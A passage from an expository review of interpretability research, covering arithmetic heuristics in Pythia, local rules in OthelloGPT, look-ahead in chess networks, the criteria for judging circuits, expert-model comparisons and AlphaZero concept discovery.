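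Two removal experiments tested whether the neurons matched to heuristics affect the model's answers. In the first, the researchers set all neurons of one heuristic type to zero. Accuracy on prompts that the heuristic covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and usually fell less on other prompts. The researchers say accuracy on the covered prompts didn't fall further because neurons don't always fire where their heuristic applies, and because several other heuristics support the same answer.

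The second experiment therefore tested each prompt separately. It removed the best-matching neurons from all the heuristics that covered the prompt, and compared this with removing the same number of random neurons from heuristics that didn't cover it. Removing the relevant neurons reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with published snapshots from its training, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This was true of every snapshot tested, starting with the earliest one that was good at arithmetic, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

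These results are good evidence that the model uses the matched neurons much as the heuristics suggest, but they don't show what share of its behaviour the heuristics explain. The 96% is the share of performance that remains when the model keeps certain parts, whatever those parts compute. The 91% is a share of neurons, and it doesn't test rules fixed in advance, because the researchers wrote the list of types after looking at activation patterns. Measuring completeness would require replacing each neuron with its written rule and checking how often the model still gives the same answer.

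The heuristics also explain little about the model's mistakes. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrongly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average, the opposite of what we would expect if the model failed because too few rules covered a prompt. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was only slightly lower on the wrongly answered prompts.

The rules stated in terms of the result also leave part of the calculation unexplained. For example, a neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if it or an earlier layer has already roughly subtracted one number from the other, but the rule doesn't describe how that subtraction happens.

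### Local rules in OthelloGPT

Researchers have often done similar work on OthelloGPT, the move-predicting network from the dictionary tests. *Emergent World Representations* found a representation of the board inside the network, and changing this representation changed the moves it predicted. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of linear probes depended heavily on how the squares were labelled. Error rates were above 20% when the labels were black, white and empty, but accuracy was above 99% when they were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move.

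Researchers proposed in 2024 that the network computes the board state using many local rules. The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one of them: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule applies regardless of who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it. Some neurons in later layers detect particular lines of discs that make a move legal.

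However, Singh and colleagues cite a later study by Jim Maar, from 2025, which identified circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move across the board. They describe these circuits as explicitly not rule-based.

Finding many local rules also doesn't exclude a general method. Othello has one short rule for legal moves, which is the same in every direction. But a network that checks all squares in parallel may need a separate component for each square and direction, even if the components together carry out that one rule.

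Singh and colleagues tried to find the local rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, at most four levels deep, to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The trees predicted activation with an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (45%). Linear models predicted activation less well, which suggests that these neurons respond to combinations of conditions.

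They then ran the replacement test that the arithmetic study lacks. In whole groups of layers, they substituted the trees' predictions for the activations of all neurons with an R² above 0.7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their averages. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to predicting legal moves. But the test doesn't show that rules alone could run the network, because the attention heads, the final layer and the neurons that the trees described badly still worked normally.

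A second experiment tested individual rules. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two lines of discs, either of which makes a move there legal. They set to zero the neurons whose trees respond to the first line, and compared positions where only that line was present with positions where only the second was. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the centre:

| Effect on the square's probability | First line present | Second line present |
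|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% of positions |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.76% of positions |

The removal had a larger effect on the line it targeted, by a factor of two to ten depending on the measure. Even so, the square kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of the positions. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has other ways of predicting the move, which their rules miss.

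### Look-ahead in a chess network

Material, mobility and king safety all describe the current position. Strong players also work out what will happen next, and the network of Leela Chess Zero seems to do the same. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without its external search, on puzzles with one best line of play. In one example, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and the third move in the line is checkmate by White's rook.

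The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could intervene on one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original. In layer 10, copying the activations of the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of 61 other squares averaged 0.55.

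Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

This is strong evidence that an account made only of rules about the current position would leave out something that Leela uses. Such rules might still predict many of its moves, because simple rules often favour good moves too. This study can't show how often Leela relies on look-ahead, because the researchers deliberately chose positions where simple rules were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only about 22,500, those that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. The effects were also weaker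 in puzzles where the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move.

In some puzzles, Leela's middle layers rank the winning move first but its final output doesn't, so look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 of these puzzles and found similar results. In 61.6% of them, cutting the single connection between the two landing squares had a larger effect than cutting the attention head's other 4,095 connections together.

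To measure the late layers' tendency towards safe play, they used expert concepts from Stockfish 8. For each layer, they multiplied the probability it gave each legal move by how much that move would change a concept's score, then added the results. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 10, its preference for king safety is 14 − 3 = 11.

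Pushing the activations against the preference for safety also helped on a general collection of puzzles. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats in one late layer raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Pushing in random directions had much less effect. However, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before the intervention, so the push did more than uncover solutions that a layer had already ranked first.

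In the puzzles where the network chooses a safe move over the winning one, an account based only on look-ahead would fail to predict its move, and one based only on safety would not explain why the middle layers prefer the winning move. How well an account does also depends on which of the network's outputs it is meant to explain. A second output scores positions, and in 97% of these puzzles it scored the position after the winning move higher than the position after the chosen move. A safety rule that predicts the chosen moves well could therefore explain the scores poorly.

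### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Research on circuits has its own meaning of "complete", which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The rule is to find the names, discard any that appear twice and give the one that remains. They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that seemed to carry out these steps and judged it by three criteria.

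The average difference between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one was 3.56 for the full model. It was 0.46 lower for the circuit alone, with every other attention head fixed at an average value.

A circuit C is faithful to the model M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The gap is 0.46, which is 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so Wang and colleagues say that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

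But a faithful circuit can omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical chains of components, A and B, and either one alone gives a score of 3.5. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful. Removing A from both the circuit and the model reveals the problem, because the circuit's score falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3.5. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model remain similar after the same removals. For every set K of components in the circuit,

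incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are far too many sets to test them all. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets, or all heads of one kind, the differences were small. A search for the worst case found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score.

Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Each component v must make a difference once some other set K is gone:

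minimality score = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

Every head in the circuit passed, although some changed the score by only about 1% of the model's total.

Unlike an explained share, which concerns the model's outputs, this kind of completeness concerns its parts. A list of every component in the model is perfectly faithful and complete but explains nothing. Conversely, a short rule might predict the model's answers almost perfectly without identifying any of the parts that produce them. The circuit criteria also compare averages, so if a circuit's score is too high on half of the sentences and too low by the same amount on the others, the faithfulness gap is zero even though the circuit matches the model on none of them.

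A circuit's faithfulness also depends on the sentences it is tested on. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to find small circuits for the same task in GPT-2. One circuit scored 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

Wang and colleagues also used the rule to predict a failure. If the model picks the name that appears only once, it should make more errors when both names appear twice. They added a sentence that repeated the right name, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the share was 0.4%. This tests the rule itself and requires no access to the network's activations. But even with the right name repeated, the model answered correctly more than three-quarters of the time, so it can't be using only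 this rule.

### How interventions mislead

Removing a component can cause damage simply because it puts the network into an unusual state. Later layers may depend on the component's typical value even if they don't use its variation, and zero may be far from typical. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, so they instead used average activations from sentences with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. The arithmetic and Othello experiments both set neurons to zero. Their comparisons with other neurons or other lines of discs make it unlikely that general damage explains the results, but it may have inflated the effects.

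Swaps are less disruptive because each activation comes from a real input, but the combination may still be impossible. In the two-input network above, taking h₁ from the input a = 1, b = 0 and h₂ from a = 0, b = 1 produces the pair 0.45 and 0.5, which no input gives. The network's output for this pair is one of the six failures. It is debatable whether such a failure is evidence of how the network treats real inputs.

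Backup components cause the opposite problem, where removing something important has only a small effect. In GPT-2, the heads that Wang and colleagues call name movers copy the right name to the output. Removing all of them reduced the score by only 5%, because other heads took over, some of which had been doing something different before. A weak effect is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use a rule. One check is to look for a second copy of the information. Singh and colleagues removed the directions that their probes used to read the Othello board, then trained new probes. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is what guessing among three categories would give, so there was no second copy that a linear probe could read.

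The most serious problem for interchange accuracy is choosing what to swap. A rotation can only find quantities that lie along directions, and networks may store some information in more complicated ways. A more flexible mapping might find that information, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between activations and the rule's quantities can be arbitrarily complicated, then, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly. They confirmed this on the task with Mary and John. With a flexible enough mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% for untrained language models with random weights, and also for the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

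As with flexible probes and surrogates, fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network is a helpful control, because it shows how much of the score comes from the mapping. Sutter and colleagues also found that the mapping could be simpler the longer a model had trained, so the complexity needed for a given score is informative too. However, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

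Hardly any of the rules in these studies came from experts. Nikankin and colleagues list their own choice of heuristic types as a limitation, and the Othello rules came from inspecting neurons or fitting trees to them. Such rules can describe a network well even if no arithmetic teacher or Othello player would recognise them. To test the coach's king safety rule, a researcher would instead start by writing down the rule, then find where the network represents king safety, swap in the value from another position, and check whether the score changes by the amount the rule predicts.

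Geiger, Lu and colleagues came close to this by testing a theory from logic and linguistics on two networks that had learned to judge pairs of sentences. In the theory, the relation between two sentences is found by combining the relations between their phrases. The BERT-based network, which was right 88% of the time, partly followed the theory's structure. The other network, an older design that was right 46% of the time, showed no sign of it.

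## What the rules leave unexplained

Even good rules leave part of a network's output unpredicted. In the invented chess example, the coach's three rules explained 70% of the variance in the network's score after refitting. The other 30% was the residual, the part of the output that the surrogate fails to predict. It is tempting to treat this as knowledge that the machine has and people lack, but a residual can contain at least four things:

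1. Badly coded rules. Experts have the right idea, but the function for it gets some cases wrong. AlphaZero's queen trades are a likely example, since any coach would have counted the recapture.
2. Tacit knowledge. Experts take something into account that nobody has written down.
3. Knowledge that only the model has.
4. The model's errors, including preferences that it acquired by chance in training.

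Researchers can help to tell these apart by checking whether experts judging the same cases depart from the rules in the same direction as the model, and whether adding the residual to the rules improves predictions of the right answer.

| Content of the residual | Do experts' judgements share it? | Does it help to predict the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Badly coded rules | Yes | Usually |
| Tacit knowledge | Yes | Usually |
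| Knowledge only the model has | No | Yes |
| The model's errors | Rarely | No |

To distinguish badly coded rules from tacit knowledge, a researcher can show experts the cases with the largest residuals. If the experts immediately say that White is about to recapture, and a corrected function shrinks the residual on new cases, the rule was badly coded. If they agree with the network but can't say why, the knowledge is probably tacit.

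The second comparison requires a right answer that doesn't come from the experts. In chess, a very deep search can supply one, and in medicine, a patient's later health can. With school essays, human grades are the only standard, so it is hard to tell whether a network that departs from them has detected something the graders missed or made a mistake. Real residuals also contain both correct departures and errors. When the jet network departed from the six physics quantities, it was wrong almost as often as it was right.

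### Measuring what experts and the model share

Psychologists have a formula for the first comparison from the lens model, which they use to study how people judge something they can't observe from cues they can. Brunswik Society (2025) describes an early application by Kenneth Hammond, in which ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

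As *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* sets out, the researcher fits two weighted sums of the same cues, one to the judgements and one to the true values. In a study that *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* uses as its example, the judgements came from physicians looking at biopsy slides, and the true values were how long the patients survived. To compare experts with a network, the network's output can take the place of the true values, with the expert rules as the cues. The equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 then splits their agreement into two parts:

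agreement = G · R1 · R2 + C · √(1 − R1²) · √(1 − R2²)

Agreement is the correlation between the experts' scores and the network's. R1 is the correlation between the experts' scores and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts them, and R2 is the corresponding correlation for the network. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and C is the correlation between the two residuals. The equation has no cross terms because the residuals of a linear regression are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the cues. This is exact for the cases used to fit the regressions but approximate for new ones.

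Suppose that R1 and R2 are both 0.8, G is 0.95 and C is 0.5. Then

agreement = 0.95 · 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.608 + 0.18 = 0.788

The rules alone would produce an agreement of 0.608. The remaining 0.18 comes from cases where the coaches and the network depart from the rules in the same direction. Since C² is 0.25, the coaches' residual can account for a quarter of the variance in the network's residual. That residual makes up 36% of the variance in the network's scores, so 9% of the total variance reflects something the coaches also respond to but the weighted sum leaves out.

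A high C suggests that the experts and the network share knowledge that is missing from the rules, which could be a missing rule or an interaction between existing ones. If C falls sharply when flexible functions of the same rules replace the weighted sums, an interaction is the more likely explanation. C can also be high because the experts and the network make the same mistakes, which only a comparison with the correct answers would reveal.

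A low C is harder to interpret, because human judgements are noisy. If half of the variance in a coach's residual is noise that would change if he judged the same positions again next week, C can't exceed 0.71 (the square root of 0.5), even if the network shares everything else. Averaging the judgements of several coaches would reduce this problem. Otherwise, a researcher could easily mistake tacit human knowledge for knowledge that only the network has.

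### Rules that experts state and rules that they follow

Experts do not always describe their own rules accurately. In 1971, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared the weights people said they gave to each cue with the weights that best predicted their judgements. People tended to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how heavily they relied on a few major ones.

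A coach might say that he weighs material, mobility and king safety about equally, although his judgements mostly follow material. If the network's evaluations also mostly follow material, his stated rules will predict them badly even though his judgements and the network's are similar. The residual would then reflect his inaccurate description of his own judgement. A researcher can check for this by asking him to score a few hundred positions, fitting the weights to his scores and testing those weights on the network. Fitting to his scores rather than to the network's outputs ensures that the rules still describe human judgement. The fitted weights are uncertain when cues overlap, as material and mobility do, so small differences from the stated weights mean little.

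Records of experts at work are another source of unstated rules. In *Reversing the Lens*, Rahman, Mishra and Hu (2025) analysed about 350,000 log entries by operators of a particle accelerator, who adjust 27 settings to make its X-ray beam as intense as possible. The settings that operators mentioned together formed three groups, which were nearly the same for novices and experts. Specialists recognised one group as steering the beam and another as controlling its energy and compression. Within the groups, the settings became more closely connected as operators gained experience. Such patterns can help researchers decide what to ask experts about, though they don't explain why an expert changes a particular setting.

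### Using a strong model to find the gaps

Reading through a theory's largest errors is an old way to find out what it lacks. When the theory is about people, many of the largest errors are noise. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, express the problem as

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

where y is the observed behaviour, f is people's true tendency, g is the theory's prediction and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the theory's true squared error averages 0.01 and the noise variance is 0.04, four-fifths of the average squared residual is noise.

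Their remedy, scientific regret minimization, is to train a neural network on a very large dataset and compare the theory with the network's predictions instead of with the data. The theory is then penalized only for missing what was predictable. This works once the network's errors are small enough compared with the noise. Nobody can check that directly, so the researchers waited until the network predicted better than the theory did.

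They tried this on 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. In their starting theory, each type of character had a value, and a side's score was the sum of its characters' values, minus penalties if the side was crossing illegally or if the car had to swerve to save it.

The theory's largest error against the raw data was in a dilemma between killing four people and killing four pets. In the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people, so the 99.4% was probably a fault in the data. A researcher who started with this error would have looked for a rule to explain something that people don't do.

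The largest differences from the network were more useful. They involved people crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. In one such dilemma, the theory predicted that 70% would kill the people, compared with 27% for the network and 30% in the data. The researchers therefore added a rule that people come before animals, whatever the other considerations. After four rounds of such additions, the theory predicted held-out decisions almost as well as the network:

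| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Values of characters only | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Starting theory | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| After one round | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| After four rounds | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |

The final theory and the network can be equally accurate and still make different predictions, as the jet classifiers showed. The guided search for jet formulas relied on a similar idea, since it used a network to avoid trying to fix errors that no classifier could correct.

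The residuals partly reflect what one network learned by chance. To learn what such networks generally learn, researchers could compare the rules with the average output of several separately trained copies, which would remove much of this chance variation. This averaging is unnecessary when the aim is to explain one particular network.

*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automated the process. The strong model, Centaur, had learned to predict human choices from a large collection of psychology experiments. In the test task, people chose the better of two products using ratings from four experts, whose reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. A language model received the theory's code and the choices that Centaur predicted noticeably better than the theory did, then rewrote the theory. After five rounds, the revised theories averaged 80.7 on a measure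 that combines fit with a penalty for extra parameters, where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5 and the best theory 71.7. Many of the revised theories gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which puts them between the textbook strategies of following the most reliable expert who prefers one product and of weighing up all four experts.

### Why new rules need fresh data

A rule that someone writes after looking at residuals will usually fit those residuals, whether or not it is true. If a researcher tries 1,000 useless rules on 100 positions, the best one will typically explain about a tenth of the variance in the residual by chance. Trying rules informally has the same effect, and is harder to correct for because nobody counts the attempts.

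Binz and colleagues' measure penalises each theory's parameters but not the search through many versions of it. They also don't report how well the final theories predict choices that weren't used in the revisions. The 71.7 is the best result of many runs, so it probably makes the theory look somewhat better than it is.

Agrawal and colleagues ran three new experiments and registered their predictions in advance. In one, participants chose between saving a person and a dog. They saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people, as the researchers had predicted from the revised theory. In another, the researchers predicted four differences in how people judge children who cross illegally and found three. They also predicted no difference in eight other comparisons and were right about seven. All eight predictions in the last experiment held. Most of the patterns were therefore real,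 but a researcher would have needed the new data to know which ones.

A researcher can easily get fresh data from a trained network by running it on more inputs. They can use one set of positions to fit the weights, a second to look for new rules and a third to measure the final score. The third set is no longer fresh once someone changes a rule after seeing that score.

### Concepts that human games seem to lack

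Schut and colleagues looked directly for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people don't. They defined a concept as a direction in the activations of one layer, and found candidates by comparing lines of play. From a given position, AlphaZero's search prefers one continuation and rejects others. The researchers looked for the direction v with the smallest total weight that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

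at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ its activations at the same step of a worse line. Such a direction represents something that the preferred plan increases. Reversing the inequality gives something that the plan avoids. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Each candidate concept then had to be teachable. The researchers chose as the student the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. Students learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

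To test for novelty, the researchers ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions along which the activations varied in each set. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions they tried, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests. The novelty test is only indirect evidence about human knowledge. Human games might rarely produce a pattern in AlphaZero's network because the idea seldom comes up in play, even if grandmasters understand it.

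Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles based on these concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a description of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
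| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. The article gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, which doesn't match 7 of 15. In the preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), he rises from 38% to 44%, which would fit 7 of 16.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of three points by the usual piece values. White is better after the sacrifice because Black's pawn has moved, and would otherwise be lost. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them.

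The study is too small to show much about individual concepts. Results improved for eight of the 13, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the article reports a standard error of 0.12. Whole-number gains with that average and pattern of rises and falls would have a standard error of at least 0.32 across concepts. The gain would still probably not be pure chance, but the evidence is weaker than the article suggests.

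The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other surprising AlphaZero moves. The researchers acknowledge that the training may simply have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves, although they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance. Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, nobody has turned those concepts into functions, so they can't yet be added to the heuristic set to reduce the residual.

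### Testing whether an explanation carries over

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) presents a method that does produce functions. A language model writes a short program, called a motif, that returns true or false for any chess position. The method keeps a motif if it is true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and doesn't largely duplicate a better motif. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The method then gives the results to the language model and repeats the process, 100 times in all.

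To explain why the engine Stockfish prefers one move to another, the method selects the motifs that best separate positions reached after the two moves. It then tests whether those motifs also separate positions that were not used to select them. Eight of the test positions follow the better move and keep its advantage, and eight follow the worse move. Another eight follow the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake, so they look much like the first eight. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true in a position where the advantage had been lost.

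When the researchers simply asked language models for general explanations, most of the answers relied on superficial details. The new method raised the scores of all eight models in both chess and Go. Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 3.1% to 29.6% in chess, the highest score of the eight, and from 15.9% to 31.4% in Go.

These scores are less impressive than they may look, because a program that answered true or false at random would average about 35%. It would usually get at least three of the eight answers right in its worst group. A low average means that the typical explanation still failed on at least one kind of new position. It doesn't mean that every motif is useless, since a motif that is nearly always true or nearly always false scores close to zero. The measure is more convincing for comparing sets of motifs. Sets of motifs with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often about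 which of two continuations was better, with a correlation of 0.66. Fifteen titled players preferred the new method's explanations in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%.

The motifs describe what tends to be true in good positions, and Press and Golubev don't claim that the motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning. To study a residual, a researcher could replace the winning and losing positions with ones that a network scores higher or lower than the expert rules predict. The method might be better at recovering tacit or badly coded human knowledge than at finding anything new, because language models learn about chess largely from what people have written. Most of its motif sets include a material advantage and having two bishops, but it also found some less familiar ideas, such as comparing the share of each side's legal moves that risk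 losing the moving piece.

### Whether people could always understand the rest

Philosophers disagree about how far human concepts can capture what networks learn. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that networks develop internal structures that serve some of the functions of concepts without being full concepts. Sometimes these structures respond to a misleading cue, as did Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Boge is more concerned about networks that succeed by using a real feature of the world for which humans have no concept. Such a network probably couldn't explain the feature either, so prediction would improve while human understanding fell behind.

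Some researchers are more optimistic. Schut and colleagues conclude in a preprint that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "not beyond human grasp". McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in AlphaZero, which they take as a reason to expect that other self-taught systems will also have concepts we can understand, including new ones. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) describes a stronger view, held by Chris Olah and colleagues, that certain tasks require a universal set of concepts. Any network that did such a task well would then have the same concepts for it as humans do.

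Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The boundary therefore changes over time, since nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago. By this definition, a grandmaster who learned to find AlphaZero's moves would also have to be able to explain the concept behind them to someone before it counted as human.

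Part of the disagreement is about what counts as putting something in human terms. People can describe any network exactly if length doesn't matter, so the dispute is over whether there is always a description short enough for someone to use.

The grandmaster study can't settle this, because it tested only concepts that a weaker network had already learned from examples. That would have excluded concepts that are hard to teach before any grandmaster saw them. Failing to teach the players a concept wouldn't settle it either, since they might have needed more time or better examples. Much of a residual may also consist of thousands of small adjustments that each make sense but share no common idea, rather than further concepts. People could then understand any one adjustment without being able to predict the network's output from the whole collection.
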